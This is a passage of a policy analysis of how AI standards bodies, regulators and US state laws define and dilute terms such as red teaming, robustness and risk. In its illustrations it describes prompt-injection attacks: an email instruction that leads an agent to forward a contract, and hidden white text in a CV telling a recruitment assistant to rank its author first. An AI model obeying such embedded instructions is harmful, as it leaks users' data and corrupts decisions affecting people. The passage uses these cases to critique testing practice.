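Unsettled research is also a cause, though it cannot explain all of the European delays. The draft on logging, which means recording what a system does, was 15 months late even though engineers have known how to do this for decades. According to DIN, logging and robustness belonged to a single project that began in March 2024. Twenty-six months later, the logging text was out for enquiry, while robustness was about to start again under a new number. Tamponi and colleagues think the right test for robustness depends on context, which could explain why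 it is taking longer. Legal review could also explain the difference, so the comparison at best suggests that unsettled research added to the delay.

Drafts are also delayed because they depend on one another. The logging draft requires readers to use three other documents, on quality management, risk management and the international approach to logging, none of which was final when it was circulated. Its definition of "harm" comes from the risk management draft. If that definition changes after the German enquiry, the logging standard will have to adopt the change or use the word with a different meaning.

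### What a late standard does to a term

A committee usually describes a method as it stood when drafting began. Singapore's proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8, for example, covers only prompt-based attacks because most organisations red team that way today. That may no longer be true when the document is published, particularly for agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as email or a web browser.

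Suppose a company has an assistant that sorts its staff's email and can send replies. A tester types 500 attacks into the chat window, and the assistant never reveals anything confidential. An outsider then sends an ordinary-looking email containing an instruction to forward the latest contract, and the assistant obeys it while sorting the inbox. The attack arrived in a document, outside the chat window, and the failure was an action the assistant took. A tester who read only the assistant's replies might have missed it, seeing just a message that the inbox was sorted.

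The number of steps also matters. If an agent has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, independently of the others, it has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of going wrong during a 20-step task. Measuring failures per reply suits a chatbot but would make this agent look much safer than it is.

Under a specification written for prompts, the company could truthfully say that it had red teamed its assistant. The term would have narrowed even though its definition had not changed, because that definition would cover a smaller share of what can go wrong. SC 42 could prevent some of this by counting an incoming email as a prompt, since the model receives both as text. It could also avoid naming any technology, as the scope of 42119-7 does, but that would give testers less guidance.

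The vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, also lags behind research. It dates from 2022. In late 2025, SC 42's members approved a draft amendment on generative AI, with comments still to resolve, while an amendment on agents was only planned. The robustness series lags less. The first attack in the draft of Part 3, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, dates from 2014, but the same clause lists much newer techniques from mechanistic interpretability, so a long project can also add new material during drafting.

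The October 2025 measures could also preserve old wording. If someone pointed out during the enquiry that the European cybersecurity draft misuses "inference", and the draft still passed its vote, JTC 21 could publish it with the mistake and leave the correction for the next version.

### Whether to wait

The argument for waiting is that an early standard can lock in a bad method. If a committee had issued a robustness standard in 2015 requiring networks to withstand the Fast Gradient Sign Method, then the best-known attack, developers could have passed by training their networks on examples from that attack alone. By 2017 researchers had found that such networks often fail against attacks that take several smaller steps. Companies would have held robustness certificates for vulnerable networks, and auditors would have had no reason to look for the weakness. A committee that fixed an attack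 success rate for red teaming today would have to choose between automated judges that rate the same replies differently.

The argument for writing standards quickly is that people keep using a term while a committee is still defining it. Lawmakers put "robustness" into the AI Act without a definition, and NIST and the international network have published their own wording for capability evaluation. Companies that must comply by a fixed date will choose whatever meaning they can defend. The Omnibus warns of "divergent interpretation" between countries if support comes late, and says the delays have already made compliance more burdensome than expected.

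Parts of a standard age at different rates. A requirement to report which attacks a tester used, how many times and with what access would have been as useful in 2015 as it is now. Pass marks and lists of attacks go out of date much faster. A committee could therefore publish the reporting requirements early and hold back the rest, which would at least let readers see how old a tester's methods were.

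### What committees and agencies have tried

The rule on skipping the formal vote has been tested publicly once, and the draft did not qualify. The quality management text had unanimous support in its working group in October 2025, but at enquiry too few countries backed it, and they represented too small a share of the population. National bodies sent 1,288 comments, all of which JTC 21 could have left for the next version if the draft had passed. Instead the committee worked through them, partly in a five-day meeting in March, and the standard was published by July. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es) reports that the Commission announced its citation on 19 October. Strict time limits on resolving comments, which JTC 21 introduced in the same period, may have helped more than the shortcut.

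The wider package has had mixed results. No requested draft had reached enquiry before October 2025, but four had by the end of May 2026. Some of that progress would have happened anyway, since the quality management text was finished on the day the boards began their meeting. The risk management group also set aside contributions towards a catalogue of risks to finish the main text faster, and planned to return to them in 2026.

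JTC 21 also planned a technical report to tell companies what to expect while they waited for the standards. ETUC expected the enquiry on it in early 2026, but the report was still in development in July.

Technical specifications need fewer votes, but the one on red teaming has been in progress for 20 months. Germany's standards body, DIN, has a quicker process. It had published its specification on AI robustness by December 2020 because a temporary consortium both wrote and approved it. But only the named authors had to agree to the text, and it gives no presumption of conformity.

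Guidance outside the standard is easier to update. Spain's AESIA describes its robustness guide as support until the harmonised standards arrive and promises to revise it periodically. The guide needs revising now because its reference to prEN 18229-2 is out of date. The repository of test methods that Tamponi and colleagues propose could also be updated separately from the standard, but nobody has built it, and there is no evidence yet on whether companies would use it.

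NIST has moved fastest by publishing early drafts. Within six months of its draft on benchmark testing, the international network had built its own guidance on it, and researchers at Princeton had challenged it while NIST could still change the text. But the draft is not yet final, so evaluators in ten jurisdictions now have guidance based on wording that NIST may still revise.

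## Whether standards dilute research concepts

Late standards would matter less if they asked for as much as the research did. Critics say that they ask for less, and blame the way committees work and the people who sit on them. Their argument has four parts:

1. A committee that needs consensus settles on wording that nobody strongly opposes.
2. The companies that will have to follow a standard supply most of the experts, and they oppose demanding wording.
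3. The finished text therefore asks for a documented process instead of a result.
4. A company can then do less than researchers did and still use the researchers' word for it.

Much of this argument appears in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation of JTC 21 by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Each part of the argument needs its own evidence. For example, a standard could require only a process even if no company had sat on the committee that wrote it.

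### Consensus and weak wording

Some evidence supports the claim about consensus. An expert who works on both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that requirements "cost industry a lot of money", and that lobbying had limited many ISO/IEC texts to recommendations. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said that many stakeholders prefer standards about best practice to enforceable requirements. Replacing "shall" with "should" is an easy way to end such a dispute, because no one's sentence has to be deleted.

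The texts on adversarial robustness fit this account. Germany's DIN SPEC 92001-2, which needed only its authors' agreement, has about twelve pages of requirements on the subject, while SC 42's draft, which needs the votes of dozens of countries, has two sentences, both using "can". But the German document covers robustness in general and SC 42's covers statistical methods, so the number of people who had to agree may explain only part of the difference.

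People can also delay a standard because it requires too little. According to the same expert, American technology companies pushed JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard, as the European standard on quality management. Other members objected that it dealt with an organisation's processes, while the AI Act deals with products. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and JTC 21 eventually went through the international text line by line, keeping what fitted and departing from the rest. The same Microsoft employee was editor of both the international standard and the European project, so control of the drafting did not guarantee the outcome.

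A standard can weaken a concept for drafting reasons, without anyone lobbying for the change. The AI Act describes testing in real-world conditions as a way of gathering "reliable and robust data" and checking that a system conforms. The definition in prEN 18228, JTC 21's May 2026 draft on risk management, omits that passage. According to the source note, the committee cut it so that the definition could replace the term in a sentence, and because the passage referred to particular parts of the Act. A note under the definition still mentions conformity, but not reliable data. A later clause in the draft covers this kind of testing and may make up for the cut.

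### Who writes the European standards

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added others whom colleagues or conference pages described as members. It found 143 people, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55%. Academics and think-tank staff made up 16%, and civil society 9%. More than half of the company representatives came from European firms, but most of those firms had only one person on the list, while Microsoft and IBM had four each.

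The investigators could not confirm every membership. The Commission told them that more than 200 experts were involved, so the list covers less than three-quarters of the committee. They saw no reason to expect a bias in who was missing, but there may well be one, since a consultant looking for clients has more reason than a civil servant to advertise committee work on LinkedIn.

The European Commission accepted in its answers to the investigators that industry had a majority. But in its later reply to a complaint, it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The public cannot see the results, which are on an internal platform, and the Commission did not say how many people had answered.

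Both counts could be right, depending on how consultants are classified. Counting all 24 consultants on Corporate Europe Observatory's list as independent would give companies 38% of the members and everyone else 62%. That would be too generous, because the list includes several people from Deloitte and Ernst & Young, who hardly count as independent, though a consultant who works alone might. Consultants do not have to reveal their clients, so neither count shows how many of them speak for a company.

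The national committees matter more for the final vote, and some publish their membership lists. In Britain's committee, two of the 89 members came from civil society and more than half from industry. In the Dutch committee, 30 of 52 members came from industry. Civil society made up 4% of the French committee. These lists are better evidence than the LinkedIn search, though they don't show who does the work. An official on one national committee said that about twenty people followed the work closely and at most five wrote the standards.

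A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. Camille Dornier, who until recently had followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, described experts from one company defending each other's comments from different delegations. Another expert remembered hearing much the same point from people from seven countries, and later finding out that they all had the same line manager. If this is common, agreement between countries can be weak evidence that different interests agree.

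Unions and consumer groups have fewer people to send to standards meetings. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) said that collecting her members' comments while also attending meetings was a full-time job. ETUC runs a newsletter for JTC 21's inclusiveness group. None of the newsletter's contributors could attend SC 42's October 2025 meeting in Sydney, so they reported on it from the documents.

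These groups do have some influence, however. The EU pays an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC, which represents consumers in standards work, and €366,000 to ETUC. This funding covers all subjects, not just AI. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, convenes the working group that drafted the risk and quality management standards. ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group and has published a checklist for judging whether an AI standard protects fundamental rights. None of the three can vote on the drafts.

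#### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working papers. It also wanted better representation of groups outside industry.

The Commission replied that standards bodies are private organisations with their own rules. It said that industry had to play a central part because the work is highly technical and companies are the main users of the standards. The complainant had suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission said such rules would exclude AI providers, whose expertise the committee needs. It also argued that the public has no overriding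 interest in seeing the working papers, because a draft has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal. Earlier, the European Commission (2025) had said that civil society and rights experts took a much larger part in this work than in work on other product safety standards.

In their own reply, which the Commission attached, CEN and CENELEC said they had told the public more about this work than usual, through a website, a LinkedIn group and the inclusiveness newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. They also pointed to the enquiry, when anyone can comment on a draft through a national body. But by then the working group has already agreed on its definitions, and outsiders cannot see who proposed them.

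In her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration by the Commission. She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account, reviews the substance of their standards and is working to involve more of civil society. She also encouraged it to press those bodies to be more open and made a series of suggestions. The decision does not settle whether companies dominate JTC 21, because the case was about the Commission's conduct.

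Even a clear company majority would not prove that companies want weaker wording. Corporate Europe Observatory's list includes two people from DEKRA, which tests and certifies products and so stands to gain from strict requirements. A large developer may also accept a costly duty that its smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Finding out whether companies weakened a definition would require comparing successive drafts with the comments on them, and these documents are still not public.

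### Process, results and what a standard can add

Most of the texts call for a process, but none of the public ones on red teaming sets a pass mark. SC 42's draft on robustness lets providers choose their own thresholds. prEN 18228 requires "objective criteria" for deciding which risks are acceptable but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Hallensleben told the investigators that this common practice among standards bodies can make outcomes harder to enforce.

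But some people outside companies also think that a general standard cannot set the numbers. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, accepts that a standard may be unable to prescribe measures of accuracy and thresholds for every system. It says standards should instead ensure that the provider's choices are "demonstrably appropriate and effective". The same draft standard has to serve makers of recruitment software and heart monitors, so a committee of academics would probably leave out some of the numbers too.

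In its checklist for reviewing draft standards, the Commission asks for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, tests that others can reproduce, and requirements on the product rather than on the company's competence or resources. The draft prEN 18228 follows this advice only in part, since it includes clauses on management responsibilities and staff competence.

A required process can also be an improvement, since Feffer and colleagues found large gaps in public reports of red-teaming exercises. Under prEN 18228, a provider must write a test plan and keep it on file, report on the tests, verify that its safety measures work and judge the remaining risk. After the product is on sale, the provider must keep collecting information and act on it. A red team working under these rules would leave much more for an outsider to check than most published exercises did.

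The draft standards provide for planning, records and follow-up, but not for independent testers. This omission matters, though AI researchers also often tested their own employers' models.

Records do not make a system safe. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for years, said that a company can "tick all the boxes" for dealing with bias while the harm remains. Such symbolic compliance is a serious danger, but a written record at least gives someone the chance to notice it. A buyer who reads that the testers tried ten prompts can object to the number. The buyer could not do this if the company said only that it "red teamed" the product.

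#### A smaller scope with stricter duties

A standard can narrow a research concept and still make it more demanding, though critics sometimes treat any loss of scope as dilution. Suppose a hospital has two offers to red team its chatbot. The first covers every kind of failure, but a single employee of the chatbot's supplier does the work in a day and reports whatever seems interesting. The second covers only attacks made with prompts, but it is much more demanding. Outside testers make 5,000 attempts, publish their method, and repeat the successful attacks after the supplier has fixed the problems.

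The scope limits in Singapore's proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8 are therefore not dilution in themselves, as long as buyers know about them. Whether the work within that scope is thorough will depend on requirements that the committee has yet to publish.

### How "risk" became stricter

The history of "risk" in these standards is hard to reconcile with the critics' argument. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where the objectives are the organisation's and the effect can be good or bad. The AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm.

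Suppose a firm uses AI to sort job applications, and the system wrongly rejects 200 qualified older applicants a year. The firm saves €2 million on recruiters and expects to pay €100,000 in compensation. If the firm's objective is to cut costs, the system brings a gain of €1.9 million. An assessment of harm would instead count the 200 people who lose a fair chance at a job, and the firm's savings would not reduce that harm.

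A firm that follows ISO 31000 can make fair treatment one of its objectives, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess the effects of its AI on individuals and society. But the organisation decides how much weight to give either. The expert on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that the ISO/IEC definition would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights". The expert also said that nobody in SC 42 challenged the definition until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law.

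The Joint Research Centre found that international work on AI tended to protect the objectives of the organisations using it, and saw "fundamental differences" between that aim and protecting individuals. It wanted European standards to cover the product's whole life and to require tests of whether safety measures work, with suitable metrics and thresholds. It also noted that a document containing only guidance and recommendations cannot give a presumption of conformity. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for the Act's quality management system partly because of the meaning of "risk" in that standard.

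prEN 18228 adopts the stricter meaning. According to its scope, it deals with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". Damage to property or the environment counts when it can affect people in one of these ways. ISO 31000 appears in the title of an informative annex, while the definition of "risk management" comes from a guide to safety in medical device standards. The committee thus borrowed from a field in which risk already meant harm to patients.

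The draft also covers some deliberate misuse, since "reasonably foreseeable misuse" can be intentional, according to a note. The provider's risk analysis could therefore include a customer who tricks a chatbot into breaking its rules, a case that does not fit well under either the robustness or the cybersecurity paragraph of Article 15.

The level of protection is less certain than the meaning, because providers set the criteria for an acceptable risk. They must consider the "state of the art", which researchers usually take to mean the best result anyone has achieved. In the draft, it means generally accepted good practice, and a note adds that this does not necessarily include the latest research if it is still experimental. The committee did not invent this meaning, since the AI Act also refers to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art. But a provider could conform to the standard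 using methods that researchers already know how to beat, as long as the industry still accepts them.

Even so, a committee in which companies were well represented replaced a definition that suited them with a more demanding one. The most likely reason is that the Commission could refuse to cite the standard. Without that citation, following the standard would have given companies no presumption of conformity. Civil society experts and others had argued for the change, but the Commission's power gave the companies a reason to accept it. SC 42 has no such check. The European text is still a draft, and comments from the German enquiry, which closed in November 2026, could change it.

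### China's fixed numbers

If the problem is that companies set their own thresholds, a standard can specify the numbers instead. China has done this in GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which covers generative AI services for the public and took effect on 1 November 2025. It is a national standard issued by the state, not a consensus standard in the ISO/IEC sense or mere guidance. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, but it supports the registration of services that can influence public opinion.

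| Minimum or maximum | What it applies to | Part of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | Sampled answers that show none of 31 listed risks | Main text |
| At most 5% | Illegal or "unhealthy" content in any source of training data | Main text |
| At least 2,000 questions | Question bank for testing answers | Reference appendix |
| At least 500 questions | Bank of questions the model should refuse | Reference appendix |
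| At least 500 questions | Bank of questions the model should answer | Reference appendix |
| At least 96% by hand, 98% by machine | Sampled training data that passes a check | Reference appendix |

According to the vendor Tech Jacks Solutions, testers measure the 90% by asking a service 1,000 questions, and the service must also refuse at least 95% of 300 questions from the refusal bank. The vendor is a weaker source than the standard itself.

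Of the 41 organisations that the preface lists as drafters, 23 (56%) are companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. Corporate Europe Observatory found almost the same share of companies and consultancies in JTC 21, though it counted people rather than organisations. Evidently, a standard can still include numerical thresholds when most of its drafters are companies, if the state wants them.

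The numbers have benefits. A service that scores 85% fails regardless of its documentation, and a company cannot choose an easier pass mark after seeing its results. The bank of questions that a model should answer, on subjects such as history, religion and health, catches a service that scores well by refusing everything. Under the appendix, companies should also update all three banks at least once a month, so the questions can keep up with new attacks while the pass mark stays the same. This partly addresses the worry that a numerical standard will lock in an outdated test.

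But a single average doesn't show which risks the failures fall under. The appendix asks for at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. Suppose a service is tested on exactly 2,000 questions, with 20 on each of those 14 risks. It could fail every question on ten of them, including danger to someone's physical or mental health, and still pass with 1,800 good answers. A separate minimum for each risk would prevent this.

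The instructions for building the main question bank cover its size, its spread and how often to update it, but not how hard the questions should be, even though difficulty matters as much as number. One company could pass by reaching 95% on blunt requests that almost any model refuses, while another could fail with 88% against skilled attackers. The question banks and the list of 31 risks are in appendices for reference, so the test is less firmly fixed than the pass mark, which is in the main text.

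The numbers also cover only the risks that the state chose to count. Eight of these concern "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, and nine concern discrimination. The list doesn't mention help with biological weapons or with breaking into computers, although a catch-all for content that the law prohibits might cover both. The Chinese title uses a word that can mean "safety" or "security". The drafters' own English title has "security", but the translators at CSET mostly chose "safety" because the text is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems. A Western reader could easily take a pass as evidence of a kind of safety that the test didn't measure.

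Putting a number in a standard also doesn't guarantee that it will be enforced. CSET, which translated the standard in May 2026, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they replace their models.

### A verdict for each kind of change

Narrowing a term does not usually dilute it. The European cybersecurity draft does not cover harmful answers to ordinary users, but its red-team testing is close to what security specialists have always meant by the term, and the draft pairs it with a clause on acceptance criteria. The term is diluted when a contract or an advertisement uses it without stating the scope the standard gave it.

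Broadening a term's definition dilutes it more reliably, because even the easiest activity that fits the definition then qualifies. The clearest examples come from governments, not from committees full of company experts. The US executive order made the adversary optional in red teaming, and the international network of AI institutes lets "capability elicitation" include ordinary prompt tuning. Companies had no vote on either text, so the critics' explanation fails in these cases.

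A standard dilutes a research term that used to describe a result if it makes the term describe a process instead. This happens to robustness wherever a company can satisfy a standard by assessing and documenting it, however badly the system performs. Red teaming was always an activity, and often a badly recorded one, so the same criticism is weak there.

Researchers seldom set pass marks either, so the missing thresholds are weaker evidence of dilution than they first appear. But researchers did publish their figures, so a standard that lets a company announce only that it passed, without publishing its figure, is less demanding than the research was, even if it adds a threshold. China's standard shows that a fixed threshold does not solve this problem unless the test is also fixed and demanding.

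The meaning of "risk" became stricter in European standards because a regulator could reject the text. No regulator can reject SC 42's work on red teaming and robustness, so concepts are more likely to be diluted there than in standards that need the European Commission's approval.

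## What counts as compliance once a term is fixed

Even a badly diluted definition has no effect until a regulator, judge, auditor or customer accepts a company's use of the term as evidence. They don't all want evidence of the same thing, so a red-teaming report that helps a company under European product law may be useless to it in a Texas court.

### What the European presumption covers

In the EU, a definition gains force through the presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that if a provider follows a cited harmonised standard, public authorities have to prove that its system breaks the law. A provider that doesn't follow the standard may still comply with the law, but it has to show that it does.

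The European Commission's *OJEU Citation EC Checklist* confirms that the presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements a standard covers. A provider can therefore have that presumption for how it runs its testing without having it for how its product performs.

This is roughly the position under EN 18286:2026, the only AI Act standard that the Commission has cited so far. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the citation took effect on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) more accurately calls the standard one of the first building blocks, though it also says the standard "changes everything".

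The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), ends with a table that matches its clauses to the articles of the Act. JTC 21 revised the text after the enquiry, so details may have changed. The draft's table lists most of Article 17, on quality management, along with the duty to monitor a system after sale and the basic duty to have technical documentation. It doesn't list Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Risk management appears only as a condition. The presumption for that part of the quality system holds if the provider uses a risk management system that complies with Article 9. The Commission has not yet cited a standard for Article 9, so the provider has to show that compliance without one.

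The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act main document and annexes* describes the presumption as applying to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17. The draft nevertheless says the presumption covers the parts of Article 17 listed in its table. The Commission later cited the standard, so it presumably sees no obstacle, but a provider whose quality system is challenged in court might still have to answer the argument that the presumption does not extend to Article 17.

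The draft's clause on testing requires the provider to write test plans that suit the system's intended purpose and its foreseeable misuse. The plans must include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results, and state the test conditions so that someone else could repeat the tests. The provider must also keep written evidence of the results. The clause doesn't mention red teaming, and it lets the provider choose the limits. A plan that accepts a leak of personal data in 5% of attempts could satisfy this clause, though the system might still fail Article 15.

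The draft's definitions of "quality" and "verification" affect how much a red team's findings count. The draft defines quality as a set of characteristics that "fulfils regulatory requirements", and a note ties it to the AI Act. In ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management, quality includes what customers expect. The draft's definition is stricter in one way, since a provider can't use customer satisfaction to offset a breach of the law. Verification means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets specified requirements. But a red team's most valuable finding is often a failure that nobody had specified, and that finding would have to enter the quality system some other way, for instance through risk management.

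For recruitment software and most other sensitive uses, the Act lets the provider assess its own conformity. No outsider has to read the test plan before the product goes on sale, although an authority can ask for it later. The European Parliament and Council have postponed these duties until December 2027.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Conforming to ISO/IEC 42001 gives a company no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, but the company can pay a certification body to confirm that it meets the standard. In the first stage, auditors read the company's AI policy, its risk assessments, its assessments of how its systems affect people, and a statement that covers the standard's 38 reference controls and justifies leaving any of them out. In the second stage, they interview staff and sample records to check whether the company does what its documents describe. They return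 for shorter visits each year and repeat the full assessment every three years.

One of the 38 controls, on testing, requires the company to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI systems, and to specify criteria for doing so. An auditor might pick one chatbot, ask for the red-teaming plan, check that the people named in it did the work, and follow one finding through to the repair. She would not normally repeat the attacks. If the plan called for 200 prompts and the record showed 150, she would report the shortfall. She probably wouldn't object to a plan that called for only ten, as long as all ten were run, unless ten was plainly out of line with the company's own risk assessment.

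An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's management system because that is what the standard's requirements describe. It can remain valid while the company replaces every model it sells, and it may cover only one department. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certification bodies, forbids a certified company to put the certification mark on a product or test report. This is sensible for a company that updates its models every few weeks, because no outside auditor could examine each version. But a customer who reads "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on a website may wrongly take it as a statement about the chatbot.

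ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 overlap a good deal. The draft of EN 18286 has an annex matching its main clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company certified to the ISO standard would already have done part of the work. But the annex isn't binding, and the certificate doesn't give the company a presumption of conformity under the EU AI Act.

### Red teaming as a legal defence

Colorado came closest to writing NIST's meaning of red teaming into law. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, the state's 2024 AI act gave a company a defence if it discovered and cured a violation through feedback, an internal review process, or "adversarial testing or red teaming, as those terms are defined or used by" NIST. The company also had to otherwise comply with NIST's risk framework or a comparable one. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required the company to prove all this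 to the attorney general.

The words "defined or used" would have given companies a choice of meanings, because NIST has used the term in several ways, some of which don't require an adversary. NIST could also have changed the term's meaning in Colorado law by editing a glossary, without a vote in Colorado, so voluntary guidance would have settled a question of legal liability.

The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original law took effect (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). The new law has no such defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. It applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

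The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. A developer must describe the system's intended uses, kinds of training data and "known limitations" to its business customers, and give them instructions for use. It must also tell them about material updates and keep the relevant records for three years. The section on developers' duties doesn't require testing. The duty to disclose limitations covers only those the developer knows about, so a developer that tests less will usually have less to disclose.

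The same law shows that a legislature can define a term in detail when it wants to. Someone who receives an unfavorable decision can ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, look at the primary evidence, be trained for the task, and not default to the system's output. The last condition concerns the reviewer's behavior, which a training certificate cannot show. But the company has to offer the review only where commercially reasonable.

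Texas still has a defence based on red teaming. Its Responsible AI Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects a defendant that discovers a violation through testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). This phrase doesn't refer to NIST, so a court might have to decide what red-team testing is. A later item in the same list refers to substantial compliance with NIST's generative AI companion or another recognised risk framework.

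Lawyers disagree about how the parts fit together. Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* treats discovery through testing and compliance with NIST's framework as separate defences. Mondaq's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* reads them together, so that red teaming helps only a company that also follows a recognised framework, even though NIST calls its own framework voluntary. The quoted passage on frameworks ends with "an internal review process", which suggests a third reading, in which a company that finds a violation through internal review would need to follow a framework but one that finds it through red teaming would not. This reading seems to fit the grammar best, though a court may prefer one of the others.

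The Texas defence and Colorado's abandoned one both reward a company for finding a violation, which critics of compliance might welcome. A red team that tests the product leniently and finds nothing gives its employer no protection when somebody else discovers the problem. Colorado's new law gives developers a reason to avoid finding problems, because whatever a tester finds becomes a known limitation that the developer has to disclose.

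### The largest developers

Three more state laws apply to companies that build frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest of these companies to publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company takes account of national and international standards, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and uses outside assessors. A company that follows few standards could still meet the requirement on standards by describing its approach, but it would break the law if it didn't follow its own published framework.

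New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has much the same core requirements. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Auditors need criteria to audit against, and if they use the company's own framework, a company that promised little will pass easily. A consensus standard could supply common criteria, but SC 42 has not finished its specification on red teaming and has nothing on dangerous capabilities.

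The federal government has chosen voluntary commitments. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

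These will probably not be consensus standards, since nothing announced so far suggests that a recognised standards body will vote on them. "Internal controls" comes from financial auditing, where it means the procedures a company uses to regulate its own activities. Standards for internal controls could require a manager to approve each release without specifying what test results are needed before approval.

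### A two-day exercise under each route

Suppose a large AI developer sells a recruitment assistant, built on its own frontier model, that ranks job applicants and answers their questions. Two employees spend two days trying to make it reveal one applicant's details to another. They write a plan beforehand, record the model version, and decide that any leak will count as a failure. They type in 200 prompts, and the assistant is curt once or twice but leaks nothing. They file a clear report.

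| Route | What the developer can claim | What it cannot claim |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | It planned and recorded this test in line with its quality system | That the assistant is robust or secure under Article 15 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Its management system includes testing, and staff followed it | Anything about the assistant itself |
| Colorado, 2024 act | Nothing, because the act never took effect | A defence, even if it had, since the testers cured no violation |
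| Colorado, from January 2027 | It has told customers about the limitations it knows of | That it looked hard for others |
| Texas | It carried out red-team testing | The discovery defence, for a violation the testers missed |
| California and New York | It kept to its published framework, if the framework calls for such tests | That the exercise dealt with catastrophic risks |
| Illinois, from 2028 | It has a record to show the auditor | That the testers were independent |
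| White House accord | Nothing yet | That it meets minimum standards nobody has published |

The developer could say on its website that it had red teamed the assistant and found no leaks. Both statements would be true, and the first would fit NIST's use of the term.

The result is weaker than it sounds, even for the attacks the testers tried. If each prompt independently had a 1.5% chance of causing a leak, the testers would still have seen no leaks in 200 prompts about 5% of the time (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). They can therefore be fairly confident only that the rate is below about 1.5%. At that rate, 50,000 conversations with applicants in a year would produce about 750 leaks. The calculation also assumes that applicants and attackers will write the same sort of prompts as two employees did.

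The exercise left more serious risks untested. An applicant could hide an instruction in her CV, in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to rank her first. The testers did not try this because they used only the chat window. They also did not check whether the assistant ranks older applicants lower, which can happen without an attacker and would not show up in a search for leaks. An attacker with a month to work might learn from each refusal. The developer may also update the model next week, and the report would then describe a version no longer in use.

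EN 18286 gives an authority more grounds for a challenge than the other routes do. The draft requires test plans to cover foreseeable misuse, and hidden text in CVs is foreseeable because people have used it for years. An official would first have to request the plan, but could then argue that it was inadequate for leaving out hidden text, even if the testers had followed it exactly.

### What research on other laws suggests

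The Commission cited EN 18286 less than two months ago, too recently for research on how companies behave under it. The best-known ideas about what to expect come from studies of other laws, and applying them to AI is an inference.

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without defining it. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman used a survey of 346 organisations to trace how American employers responded. Many created equal opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination rules. Employers could adopt these visible signs of compliance without changing whom they hired. Edelman argued that the signs could spread whether or not they helped, because the law was vague and the signs were easy to see. She did not think they were all shams, and some may have helped.

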